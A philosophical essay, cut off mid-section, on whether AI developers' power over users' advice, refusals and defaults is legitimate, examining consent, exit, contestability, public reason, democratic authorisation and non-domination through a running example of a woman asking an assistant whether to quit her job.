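# The legitimacy of AI developers' power over users, and what user consent can justify

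## What power AI developers hold over users, and what legitimacy means

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, is the most widely used; others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An assistant's developer is the company that trains the system and keeps control of its behaviour after release. If a second firm builds a product on the system, "developer" means whichever of the two holds the control in question. Developers decide how their assistants answer, what they refuse, which sources they favour and when any of this changes. Political philosophers have long asked what gives anyone a right to power over other people, mostly with governments in mind, and the same question now arises about a handful of companies. Much of the question is whether users make the companies'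 influence rightful by agreeing to it, by being free to leave, or by being able to challenge it.

### A question about a job

Suppose a woman who has worked for the same firm for six years asks an assistant whether she should leave. She is bored, she has savings for four months, and a former colleague says a competitor is hiring. The reply starts with the savings, suggests a talk with her manager, and advises against resigning before she has an offer in writing. It may well be good advice. But the developer had settled much of it before she typed a word:

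- the training data, and so whose writing about work, risk and loyalty shaped the model
- the written rules, for instance whether the assistant may give a verdict or should only lay out considerations
- the tone, since a warm reply and a dry one can carry the same facts and leave her in different moods
- the refusals: perhaps the assistant will not assess whether the non-compete clause in her contract would hold up
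- the sources it favours when it looks up salaries
- memory, which determines whether a complaint about her manager that she typed in March turns up in an answer in June
- the date of the next update, after which the same question may get a different reply

She can change some of this by asking for a blunter answer, and she may be able to switch memory off or write down standing preferences. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, distinguish explicit signals like these from implicit ones, where the system infers a person's preferences from cues in the conversation. Only explicit signals are choices in any ordinary sense. She hasn't chosen softer replies if the system gives them because it infers from her messages that she is anxious.

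A developer's residual influence is the influence it still has over users once it has obeyed the law, followed their instructions and settings, and refrained from deliberate manipulation. In her case, the answer still puts the savings first and the manager second. This is a working definition, not an established term, and its boundaries are unclear, mainly for defaults that a person could have changed but never looked at. Employers make the boundaries less clear still, because an employee may be living with a setting that nobody at her firm picked. For example, OpenAI's personal agents, which it calls dots, are on by default in the workspaces of firms on its Enterprise plan, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

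Friends, career guides and newspapers also have residual influence, and nobody demands that they have a mandate for it. But an AI assistant differs from a friend, who advises only a few people and has to listen to what they think of the advice. It also differs from a career guide, which reaches many readers but stays the same once published, so any reader can check her copy against another's. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) describes the difference more generally. Some power is personal and adaptive. Iago in *Othello* has this kind, because he watches the people he stands between and adjusts what he tells them. A language or a legal system has power that reaches everybody, but no one person can quickly change it. Search engines, social networks and AI assistants combine the two kinds, since they fit each response to the individual and a few executives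 can change them for everyone at once.

### Three routes and three measures

In a companion piece, *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) sets aside "power to", the ability to get things done, and focuses on "power over". One party has power over another when it can substantially affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires, and the other cannot do the same in return. In Lazar's example, Alice wants trade secrets from Bob. She can break his arm, which affects his interests directly. She can threaten to break it, which removes his option of staying silent unharmed. Or she can show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes what he believes and wants.

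In the third case, Alice does nothing dishonest. On this account, honest persuasion is still an exercise of power, so a developer cannot show that it lacks power by showing that its assistant is truthful. The requirement of one-sidedness keeps the account from treating every good argument as an act of power. Bob can argue back, whereas the woman with the job question can argue with the assistant all evening and will at most add one conversation to a later model's training data. If she cancels her $20-a-month plan, OpenAI loses one of the more than 100 million paying customers that Mediasat reported in December 2026.

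Assistants give developers all three routes. A developer affects a person's interests directly when it closes her account, or when an agent acting for her makes a mistake that harms her. It affects her options through refusals. Lazar stresses that people can still break a law and take the consequences, whereas an image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity's face removes the possibility, at least within that service. The woman can still take her contract to a lawyer. The reply about her savings affects both her beliefs and her desires by making one risk vivid and leaving another, six more years of boredom, in the background. A developer cannot avoid this influence by aiming for neutrality, because any answer has to put something first and leave something out, and people disagree about which information matters.

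How much power this is depends on its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and dependable the effects on a person are. Scope is how much of her life and what range of her choices they affect. Concentration is how many people one party has such power over.

The degree of power is probably modest when a user asks a single question about a job, but its scope is visibly growing. According to Mediasat, Dots run all the time and act without a prompt. They watch connected email and calendars for changes the user may have missed, browse the web on a computer of their own, sign in to her accounts with her permission, and pay for purchases once she confirms. Assistants once affected only what a person read, but they can now also affect which messages she notices and where she shops.

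When many people use the same assistant, small effects on individuals can add up to a large one. If ten million people a year asked an assistant whether to leave a job, and its cautious wording kept one in a thousand from leaving, ten thousand people would stay because of a choice about wording, and none of them could tell. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic follows Lazar's example of an evenly divided electorate, in which someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter but a great deal over the result.

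### How a written rule reaches every user

Developers use the word "alignment" for the work of making a model's behaviour match chosen values or preferences. One method, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, begins with a list of principles in plain English. As Lazar describes it, engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. One copy of the model then writes two answers to each of a very large number of prompts, and another copy ranks each pair against a principle from the list. Engineers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate system that scores answers. They then adjust the first model by reinforcement learning, which means changing its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that its answers score higher. They repeat the process, adding principles as needed. After this training, the assistant more or less follows the principles without needing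 them in its prompt.

Everyone who uses the assistant gets those weights. If one principle favours answers that urge caution before steps that are hard to reverse, it will affect the advice given to every user who is thinking of resigning, even if nobody wrote it with resignations in mind. Developers add other controls, such as filters that block certain requests or outputs, and these also apply across the whole service. Lazar concludes that alignment governs users at least as much as it governs models. For example, a company that trains its model not to explain how to build a bomb constrains the person who wanted the instructions.

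Few people make these choices. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most alignment work had relied on feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines from a small number of developers and researchers, while hundreds of millions of users encountered the resulting defaults. They also show mathematically what personalisation would change. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word given the text so far, p(next word | text so far). A personalised model adds a term for the user, p(next word | text so far, user), so two people who type the same question can get different answers. The developer still decides what goes into the user term, how the system collects it and how far it may change the reply, so personalisation can shift the developer's remaining influence to these decisions without removing it.

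A developer's written rules do not guarantee how a model will behave. Claude's first constitution drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and Lazar points out that its clauses overlapped, sometimes conflicted and had no order of priority. The model therefore did much of the interpreting itself, and its developer could not formally guarantee the outcome. Lazar infers that such models exercise power over users in their own right, alongside the companies. Even if he is right about the training, this may not take much power away from the developer, which can still retrain or withdraw the model. But his description does undermine any argument from the developer's good intentions, because a well-written rule is weak evidence of what millions of people get in practice.

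### The present scale

The companies count users differently, and some seldom publish figures. Mediasat gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports a billion monthly users for Google's app, which is easier to reach than a billion weekly users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* is the most convenient collection of figures for the other companies. It draws on company statements, a stock-market filing and estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower.

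| Assistant (developer) | Users | Date | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | over 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | company, via Mediasat |
| Gemini app (Google) | 1 billion a month | October 2026 | company, via Rijo |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | company, via The News in Data |
| Claude (Anthropic) | about 245 million a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower estimate, via The News in Data |
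| Grok (xAI) | 117 million a month | March 2026 | SpaceX filing, via The News in Data |

The rows can't be added up to get a total number of users, because many people use more than one assistant and the table leaves out the Chinese services. Company counts can also be well above outside estimates. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Still, every row belongs to one of five American companies, and the first row alone shows that one developer sets the defaults for more than a billion people a week.

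ChatGPT's lead over other AI apps may be even larger when measured by time spent. In early 2026 OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, and also four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both can be true only if people spend almost no time in the apps below second place, so it is safer to treat the claim as a sign of a large lead than as a measurement. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models reached more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. Some people are presumably affected by OpenAI's choices when they use another firm's product, without knowing that OpenAI made them.

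People also use AI to find information outside the assistants' own apps. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that, by Google's count, over 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. OpenAI said that use of search within ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. These figures measure reach, but they do not distinguish people who want career advice from those who want a spreadsheet formula, or measure how much either group relies on the answers.

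### Legitimacy, good results and public approval

Legitimacy is the right to hold and use power over others. A party can use power well without having that right, and Lazar gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into health officials' manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

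A defender of the companies would say they were deciding what their own software should do, as any firm may. People in this field disagree about whether owning a product settles the matter once large numbers of people depend on it. Their disagreement is about who was entitled to decide, so evidence that the protocol saved lives or led to deaths would not resolve it. Likewise, two developers might give the woman the same excellent advice about the job, even though one answers to somebody for its rules and the other can rewrite them on a whim.

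Lazar calls the right to govern "authority" and reserves "legitimacy" for power that follows proper procedures, though he acknowledges that most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the right itself. From here on, "legitimacy" has that more common meaning. It covers two of the questions Lazar separates, how power operates and who holds it, and leaves out only the question of what power is for.

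Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that a power is rightful, and that belief can be wrong in either direction. People may be content with an assistant because they don't know that anyone wrote rules for it, and they may resent an institution that has the right to act. Heavy use of a product is poor evidence that people even hold the belief. PC Gamer quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying of the company's AI search mode that "People love it", with its billion monthly users as support. They may, but a person can love a product, use it daily, and still think that its maker should have no say in how she votes or whether she quits her job.

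Three things that users do, or could do, might give developers a right to the power they hold: consent, exit and contestability. Consent is agreement by which a person waives a claim she would otherwise have, and it is valid only if it is voluntary, informed, specific to what she agrees to, and her own to give. Exit is leaving a service for an acceptable alternative without too great a burden. Contestability is the ability of those affected to challenge a decision or rule before someone who can change it. The woman with the job question probably accepted some terms when she signed up, could install a rival assistant tonight, and may have a thumbs-down button under the reply.

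## Philosophical accounts of what would make that power legitimate

Philosophers disagree about what a right to power consists of, and whether consent, exit or contestability could give a developer such a right depends on the answer. Some think it is enough that users benefit. Others think that a company may do as it likes with its own product. Still others think that power over people requires their authorisation, however well the company behaves. Most of these theories were first developed for the state, so they need some adjustment before they can apply to the case of the woman who asked about her job.

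### What, how and who

Lazar asks what the holders of any power use it for, how they use it, and what entitles them to use it. Suppose the assistant declines to assess the non-compete clause in the woman's contract. Lazar would first ask what the refusal is for, which might be to protect people from bad legal advice. He would then ask whether the rule behind it is public, applies to everyone alike and is open to challenge. Finally, he would ask why this company gets to decide what a billion people can ask about their contracts.

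Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that good purposes and careful procedures do not settle whether a developer is entitled to exercise power. In their example, a careful investor has a friend who spends on impulse and likes risky shares. She has an excellent record, wants the best for him, and would make the decisions fairly. She would manage his money better than he does, but she still has no right to manage it. Likewise, being good at choosing chess moves or the fastest supermarket queue does not give someone the right to make those choices for other people.

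The investor would be taking over her friend's decisions, whereas an assistant that gives advice leaves the woman free to ignore it and resign. The comparison is therefore closest where a developer settles something for her, through a refusal or an agent that acts in her accounts, and looser where the assistant merely puts her savings first in its advice. But the example still shows that competence is different from the right to decide, which is all Stone and Mittelstadt need it to show.

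Those who hold power without a right to it can still use it to do things that ought to be done. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime had no right to rule but preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce the law against murder. A developer that lacks the right to govern its users may likewise have good reason to refuse them instructions for making a bomb. Lazar makes a similar allowance for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to avert a grave threat, though he thinks such cases should be rare.

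### Liberty, equality and self-determination

Lazar derives his demands from three values, starting with negative liberty, which he defines as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. If A governs B, C and D for good ends, they may suffer no interference today, but unless rules bind A, they risk A acting differently tomorrow. Strict procedures can reduce this risk, so liberty mainly supports demands about how A governs.

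Lazar also argues from relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as moral equals and whose institutions reflect this. If A alone decides what counts as a good end, and B, C and D disagree but can neither influence A nor hold A to account, then they do not relate to A as equals, however kind A's decisions are. Collective self-determination means that people jointly shape the terms on which they live together, which B, C and D cannot do if A sets those terms for them. Lazar concludes that the right to govern has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

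He adds that whoever judges right and wrong for others will sometimes wrong them by accident. People who have authorised a government have to some degree accepted that risk, and the government can say that it acts on their behalf. A company that appointed itself as judge can use neither defence.

Someone who rejects the conclusion will probably object to the step about equality. Shoppers have no equal say in what a supermarket stocks, and few of them feel insulted by that. Lazar responds by distinguishing governing from influencing. To govern, in his sense, is to settle, implement and enforce the norms of an institution or community. A platform governs when it blocks uploads that infringe copyright, because it is enforcing a norm between people, but it only influences them when it delivers a targeted advertisement. He applies all three questions to both kinds of power, but thinks "how" and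 "who" are especially demanding for governing power.

A developer both governs and influences its users. It governs when it decides that nobody may use the assistant to assess a contract. When the assistant's reply mentions savings before boredom, the developer's power is closer to influence. Much of a developer's residual influence is of this second kind, so it is unclear whether Lazar's strictest demands apply to it, though the number of people affected may be a reason to apply them.

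### Pre-Emptopolis

Most philosophical writing on authority concerns commands that people can disobey, such as laws backed by a threat of punishment. To show what this leaves out, Lazar invented Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where the inhabitants spend most of their time. The software makes it impossible to hit anyone or steal virtual property, and language models block any message that breaks the designers' rules. The city therefore has no use for laws, punishments or obedience. But its designers decide which acts and words are possible, and Lazar thinks we should clearly ask what gives them the right to do so, especially if they are a private company.

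Lazar infers that a right to govern can't just be a right to coerce. It requires the people subject to it not to resist or interfere, which is different from requiring them to obey. He doesn't predict a city governed entirely by removing options instead of forbidding them, and he thinks control that perfect is probably unachievable. But an AI assistant's refusal is a small instance of such control, because it also removes an option.

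Pre-Emptopolis also lacks publicity and room for open resistance, two protections that law provides almost by accident. Legislators have to publish laws because people can't follow rules they don't know, and publication lets people criticise them. Since anybody can break a law, people can also resist it openly and recruit others. Lazar compares this with insurance, which worked only if lucky customers subsidised unlucky ones, because nobody could predict who would be unlucky. If genetic sequencing made prediction possible, society would have to create that fairness on purpose, at a cost. Software that removes an option works equally well in secret, so developers would have to provide both protections deliberately.

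Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, doubts that law and software differ so much. Law can also remove options without threatening anyone. Women in the United States could not have credit in their own name until 1974 because the option did not exist for them. She contrasts options that exist only through social recognition, such as marriage or a credit record, with general-purpose ones such as speech. Institutions can withhold a credit record completely, on paper or in code, but they have trouble blocking particular uses of speech. For example, when protesters in China held up blank sheets of paper, supporters got past online filters by repeatedly posting the characters for "good", "yes" and "correct".

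Users can ask an assistant for text for all kinds of purposes, and if it refuses, they can reword the request. A real assistant's restrictions are therefore easier to get around than those in Pre-Emptopolis. Jørgensen's examples make developers' power look less novel but no easier to justify, because the women without credit also had a complaint.

### The Oversight Board and the duty to explain

A company might respond by binding itself, much as Facebook (now Meta) did when it created the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what people may post. Lazar thinks the Board's decisions often look reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he denies that it has authority to govern, because the company created it unilaterally. A developer that convened an expert panel to write its assistant's rules would be in the same position. The panel might make the rules better and the company's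 conduct more predictable. These are real gains, but on Lazar's view they don't settle who has the right to govern.

Even people with a right to govern have to be able to show that they have it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) sets a publicity requirement that those who authorise a power must be able to determine whether its holders are using it properly and have a right to it. If a town appointed 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and kept no record, a constable who ordered a passer-by to pick up rubbish she didn't drop couldn't prove his appointment. His order would give her no reason to comply, so the town would have failed to give him authority. Lazar also thinks secrecy undermines equality, because people who cannot tell whether the powerful treat them as equals do not have equal relations with them.

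On this account, developers owe explanations mainly to the political community and secondarily to individual users. They need not explain every reply, as long as a reasonably competent citizen could find out which rules the system applies, on what evidence, how consistently, and who approved them. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to benefit recipients it classed as overpaid. A class action later exposed the income-averaging rule behind the notices, which Lazar says the system should not have applied. For career advice, the comparable disclosure would cover the principle that favours caution, tests of how that principle changes replies about resigning, and who approved it.

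Many patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, and users might feel the same about advice. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to check results, doctors whom patients have good reason to trust, and interests that doctor and patient share. A developer would need the same conditions to justify giving advice it can't explain, and it is hard to say what would count as success in a trial of career advice. Lazar accepts that secrecy may sometimes be necessary too, since people can evade a filter more easily once they know how it works. He suggests explaining such systems to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as armed forces should do with theirs. Even full disclosure would not give a developer a right to govern, because the company could still have made every rule by itself.

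### Benefit to the user

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service. On his account, a person should follow an authority's directives if doing so helps her act on the reasons she already has better than relying on her own judgement would. A clear example is a patient who takes the dose her pharmacist specifies because she could only guess at it herself.

This account is appealing for AI assistants because it doesn't depend on users ticking a consent box or on an election that won't take place. It also explains why people sensibly defer to those who know more. Suppose the woman wants more interesting work and cannot afford to go long without pay. If the cautious default makes her more likely to find that work without a long gap in pay, the developer can claim to have served her by her own standards.

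But Raz's test applies to each person separately. A default that protects someone with four months' savings may hold back someone whose partner earns enough for two, so the developer can't meet the test by showing that users do better on average. It could personalise the advice, but it would have to collect more information about each user. Raz was also writing about directives, which people can recognise and decide to follow, whereas users can't decide to follow a default they don't know about.

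Raz also accepted that, for some decisions, making them oneself matters more than making them well. Plausible examples are whether to leave a job and how to run one's own finances, so the careful investor example is a weaker objection to Raz than it first appears. Stone and Mittelstadt still differ from Raz on whether a person who is served well has any complaint left. They think she does, because serving her well doesn't explain why this particular party was entitled to decide.

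### Ownership and free exchange

A defender of the companies can argue that their power is legitimate because they built the assistants. On this view, the developer designed the model, pays for the computers, and doesn't owe strangers an answer to any particular question, just as a bakery may stop making rye bread without holding a vote. If the developer may withhold the assistant altogether, it seems that it may also offer one that declines legal questions.

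The critics accept part of this. Lazar exempts decisions over which a person is rightly sovereign, including some about what benefits to give others. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a girl may choose her birthday dinner regardless of what her brother would prefer. The dispute is over whether a developer's choice of how an assistant with a billion users behaves is this sort of decision.

Lazar distinguishes between power held in a community's name, power held on its behalf, and power held by its leave. Governments hold power in the community's name. Ordinary companies hold market power by its leave, meaning that the community tolerates that power and places few procedural requirements on it. Some companies act on the community's behalf by doing what a public body might otherwise have done, as when platforms enforce copyright or laws against Holocaust denial. Lazar thinks the standards for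 public bodies apply to these companies with much the same force.

A developer can fall on either side of this line. Choosing a warm tone looks like ordinary commerce, but answering citizens' questions about public services does not. The British government has tested a chatbot powered by ChatGPT, GOV.UK Chat, for that purpose. Stone and Mittelstadt suggest that this gives OpenAI a worrying and perhaps illegitimate power over how people deal with their government.

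If companies hold their power only because the community permits it, the community may attach conditions to it. People who think property rights exist before any community grants them will reject that premise, and nothing about AI will settle the disagreement. But even on their view, the company owns the model, and owning it doesn't obviously entitle the company to influence how a user sees her employer or a candidate for office when the assistant describes them to her. A defender of this influence would have to argue that users agreed to it, which is a different argument from ownership.

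### Public reason

People disagree about how much a career should matter, and better evidence won't make them agree. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. He thought people defending such a constitution must use public reason, which relies on common sense and uncontroversial science rather than any one religion or philosophy of life. Reuben Binns has proposed public reason as common ground for disputes between those who run automated decision systems and those subject to them. The idea suits AI assistants fairly well, because a developer would need only rules that it could defend both to a devout Catholic and to someone who lives for surfing, without having to know which theory of the good life is true.

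Such reasons settle little. Rawls meant them for basic rights and the structure of institutions, where he thought there was enough agreement. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of software that predicts reoffending. It will wrongly flag some people and miss others, and reasonable people differ over how to weigh one mistake against the other, because they judge the harms of prison and crime differently. Deciding how cautious career advice should be raises the same kind of problem. Everyone can accept that an assistant shouldn't push people into destitution, but they won't agree on how many years of dull work a given amount of security is worth.

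Lazar thinks software makes neutrality even harder, because a designer has to build each option and decide how prominent to make it, and so can't permit something without supporting it to some extent. A legislature, by contrast, can set outer limits and say nothing about what people do within them. Jørgensen finds this exaggerated, since a platform that lets people post text doesn't endorse every sentence they post, and lawmakers aren't neutral either when they decide whom to recognise as a parent. Jørgensen seems right about platforms, but an AI assistant writes the sentences itself, so its developer can't distance itself from them as Twitter could from a user's post.

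Public reason may still settle a few questions. Iason Gabriel has argued that some technical systems now belong to the basic structure of society, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reasons would be complete enough for questions at that level. Public reasons could presumably rule out an assistant that gave women worse career advice than men, while leaving open how cautious the advice should be.

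### Democratic authorisation

When people have no shared reasons to settle a question, they can still vote on it. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that any shared life restricts freedom, but they object to some people deciding for others. Democracy meets this objection by giving each person equal influence over the decision. Following the philosopher Niko Kolodny, they call for representatives whom people elect on clear policies and whose decisions people can contest, rather than a popular vote on every setting.

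The representatives also do not have to understand neural networks. A parliament that authorises insurance companies sets capital requirements and forbids discrimination, then lets the companies work out each premium. It could likewise set limits for assistants and leave the tuning to engineers.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued against much of this programme in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he denied that AI creates any new need for legitimacy, because organisations use it within systems that already coerce people and it does not make that coercion more pervasive. He also pointed out that equal influence requires citizens to have adequate social and economic resources, and no democracy has fully achieved this.

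Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation of power needs justifying whether or not it is coercive, and that one arises whenever the parties or the kind of power changes. For example, COMPAS, a program that assesses defendants for pretrial detention decisions, gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. On inequality, they say that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can still confer some. They agree with Himmelreich that existing legislatures and regulators should govern AI.

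The reply is convincing for COMPAS, where a firm acquired part of a public power, but less convincing for career advice. Every successful new product creates some new relation of power, and presumably nobody wants a vote on each. Stone and Mittelstadt say that the right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the method is. So Himmelreich's doubt still raises the question of how much new power there has to be before anyone needs to authorise it.

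Lazar would dispute the insurance model for another reason. When a state regulates a developer, it governs the company, but the company still governs its users. He thinks the state's permission carries some moral weight for users who are members of that state, though less as the service takes up more of their lives, and is morally irrelevant to everyone else. On this view, an American statute would give OpenAI no authority over a user in Nairobi, and no legislature represents everyone who uses ChatGPT. Lazar also asks on what basis the companies consider themselves authorised to build systems this powerful.

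### Non-domination

Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers give the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could at any moment, so the slave depends on the master's continued goodwill. They consider the slave unfree because he lives under domination, which means that someone else has the power to interfere with him at will. On this view, the master's good behaviour doesn't end the domination, and a developer's good behaviour wouldn't end its domination of users either.

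Theorists of domination have written mostly about states. In *Public Actors Without Public Values*, Taylor (2021) applies the concept of domination to technology firms, using three conditions from Frank Lovett: an imbalance of power, dependency and arbitrariness. One of her cases is Cash Paymaster Services, owned by the technology firm Net1, which distributed welfare payments digitally in South Africa. Cash Paymaster Services had a monopoly, and it used recipients' data to create a market where other Net1 companies sold them products and were paid straight from their welfare accounts. A court case exposed corrupt practices, but the company kept its contract because the payments had to continue. Recipients could not realistically refuse its services.

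An AI developer fairly clearly meets two of these conditions. The woman has no comparable power over the developer, and next week it can change how its assistant talks about resigning without explaining why. Dependency varies more. She can ask a friend, but someone whose benefits office answers only through a chatbot may have nobody else to ask. Taylor suggests that where people can no longer opt out, companies may have to meet the standards set for public bodies. Governments do not always help hold companies to those standards. When Britain gave Amazon access to National Health Service material for its Alexa devices, the health department kept parts of the contract secret to protect Amazon's commercial interests.

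Lazar chose not to build on the ideal of non-domination. He thinks it impossible to remove every possibility of interference, and undesirable to try, so he prefers to talk about reducing the risk. He also thinks that non-domination conflates liberty, equality and self-determination, which explain more separately. A republican could answer that a slave may face very little risk of interference and still be a slave. Similarly, an AI developer with a long record of restraint may have reduced the risk to its users, but on the republican view it dominates them until somebody else can stop it from interfering.

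### Starting from the user, and the case of newspapers

All these accounts start from the party that holds power and consider what entitles it to that power. Jørgensen prefers to start from the people subject to power and ask what options they must have to avoid oppression. She follows Iris Marion Young and other feminist philosophers, who wrote about areas such as the family, where often no single person holds the power. The same could be true of assistants. If five companies trained their models on much the same text and all five models advised bored employees to be cautious about leaving their jobs, nobody would have decided that those employees should stay. There would be no decision to authorise, but Jørgensen could still ask what the employees had lost.

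Jørgensen borrows the idea of a right to the city from the philosopher Quill Kukla and proposes a similar right in digital life. Kukla's right includes the ability to change the city's spaces as well as use them. This does not settle Lazar's question, because a developer could grant its users generous options and withdraw them a month later. Jørgensen in effect accepts this when she says that people should have appropriate influence over the rules that govern them.

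Newspapers and search engines also shape opinion without a mandate, and a law requiring newspapers to seek one would threaten free speech. This comparison makes it harder to explain why the developer of an assistant should need a mandate.

Lazar can accept the parallel with search engines. He counts them among the systems that need justifying, so the comparison raises doubts about search engines without justifying anyone else's power. Newspapers are harder for him. He could say that an editor influences readers without governing them, but the same defence would apply to the career advice. He could also appeal to the stakes. He concedes that these systems have less power than states, but points out that they affect friendship, romance and family life, which liberal governments mostly leave alone. An assistant that the woman has told about her savings and her manager does reach further into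 her life than a newspaper, but the difference is one of degree. It is a good reason to hold assistants to stricter standards, but not yet a reason for a vote.

So the parity objection seems to refute the claim that shaping opinion always needs a mandate. It is much weaker when a developer rules out a kind of request for everyone at once, or when its agent acts in people's accounts, because newspapers do nothing comparable.

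### What a developer would have to do tomorrow

If the developer wants to keep its assistant's cautious default on questions about resigning, what it has to do depends on which account of legitimacy is right.

| Account | What the developer would have to do | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | Switch the default off for people whom it does not help to act on their own reasons | Results for different kinds of user |
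| Ownership and free exchange | Keep its contracts and avoid fraud; the default can stay | Its terms and its conduct |
| Public reason | Defend the default without a contested view of the good life, or leave the weighing to the user | The reasons it gives and acts on |
| Democratic authorisation | Stay within limits that an elected legislature has set | The law, and whether users could vote for those who made it |
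| Non-domination | Let an outside body block or reverse changes to the default | Cases in which that body did so |
| Publicity | Disclose the rule, its tested effects and who approved it | Whether outsiders can reconstruct the decision |
| Rights of the governed | Let users see the default and change it | Whether users find the control and it works |

The developer could publish its rule and add a setting within about a day, but it could not authorise itself, because a legislature would have to do that. Some of the instructions also conflict. If a hidden default helped people more than a visible one, a developer that cared only about benefit would have a reason to keep it hidden, while Lazar's publicity requirement would oblige it to tell someone. Philosophical argument can help us choose between these standards, but determining whether a particular company meets one requires evidence, such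 as whether people who took the cautious advice were later glad that they had stayed.

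## Philosophical arguments over what users' consent can authorise

A developer that can't justify its influence over users by owning the model can still point out that they agreed to it. Consent often changes what people may do to one another. A surgeon doesn't commit assault by operating on a patient who agreed to it, and an invited dinner guest isn't a trespasser. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that consent can both permit others to do what they would otherwise have no right to do and commit the person who gives it. Developers typically seek both effects through an assistant's terms of service, which let the developer decide how the assistant answers and forbid users to get around its filters.

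The argument goes further for political power. As Stone and Mittelstadt set it out, each person should be free to run her own life, and a state that makes her obey a law she dislikes takes away some of that freedom. But if she chose to give the state this power because she thought it served her interests, the power extends her freedom. The same reasoning applies to the woman who asked whether to leave her job. She wanted advice and picked an assistant to get it from, and it would be patronising to tell her that this choice doesn't matter. Her choice also explains why this company may advise her even though another might do it better, which good results can't explain.

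A developer also has less to prove than a state. Governments claim that citizens have a duty to obey them, whereas a developer mostly needs its users to have no complaint about how its assistant influences them. Users' consent may therefore be enough to justify giving them advice, even if consent can't establish a duty to obey.

### The highway and the ship

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can subject them to a government. He held that people who have never declared their consent can still give tacit consent through their conduct. In his view, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even someone who takes a room for a week or travels on the highway.

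A year of using an assistant looks like a good case of tacit consent, since the woman has enjoyed the service and may stop whenever she likes. But Locke's limits on tacit consent make it less useful to a developer. The obligation begins and ends with the enjoyment, and it doesn't make anyone a member of the society. He compared such a person to a guest who stays with another family for a while and follows the house rules until he leaves. If the woman cancels her subscription in December, the developer's rules no longer bind her, but the assistant's influence can continue, because she may still be in the job it advised her not to leave.

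Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), agreed that consent is the best foundation for government where it exists, but he thought it had hardly ever existed. He doubted that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages freely chooses to stay in his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and would drown if he left. In Hume's view, the man doesn't freely consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard.

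Hume also argued that, even when leaving is easy, people can give tacit consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice. People born under a government usually think they owe it allegiance by birth, so their staying can't express a choice. He thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

The woman resembles the foreigner more than the sleeping passenger, because she had managed her career without an assistant and signed up as an adult. But unlike the foreigner, who knew the laws before he arrived, she didn't know the rules the assistant would follow when advising her. An employee whose firm's software comes with an agent already switched on is closer to the passenger, and so is anyone who has used an assistant since primary school.

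Political philosophers have almost universally given up theories that base a state's authority on actual consent, largely because so few citizens have given it. Developers don't have that problem, because practically every account holder has clicked "agree" to some terms. The remaining dispute is over whether that consent was valid and how much it covered.

### A click in January

The philosopher A. John Simmons is a leading critic of consent theories of the state. His Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Consent* (1998), groups the conditions for binding consent under knowledge, intention, competence, voluntariness and acceptable content. Suppose a woman clicked "agree" in January, complained to an AI assistant about her manager in March and asked about leaving in June. The developer updated the assistant in September, and she kept using it until the end of the year.

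Consent may not bind someone if the other party deceived her, or if she was unaware of crucial facts through no fault of her own. The woman knew in January that she would be talking to software and that it could make mistakes. She didn't know that one of its written principles was to be cautious about steps that are hard to reverse. If she skipped the terms, as many people do, some of her ignorance was her own fault. But she probably wouldn't have learned about the principle from the terms, let alone how it affects advice to people thinking of resigning.

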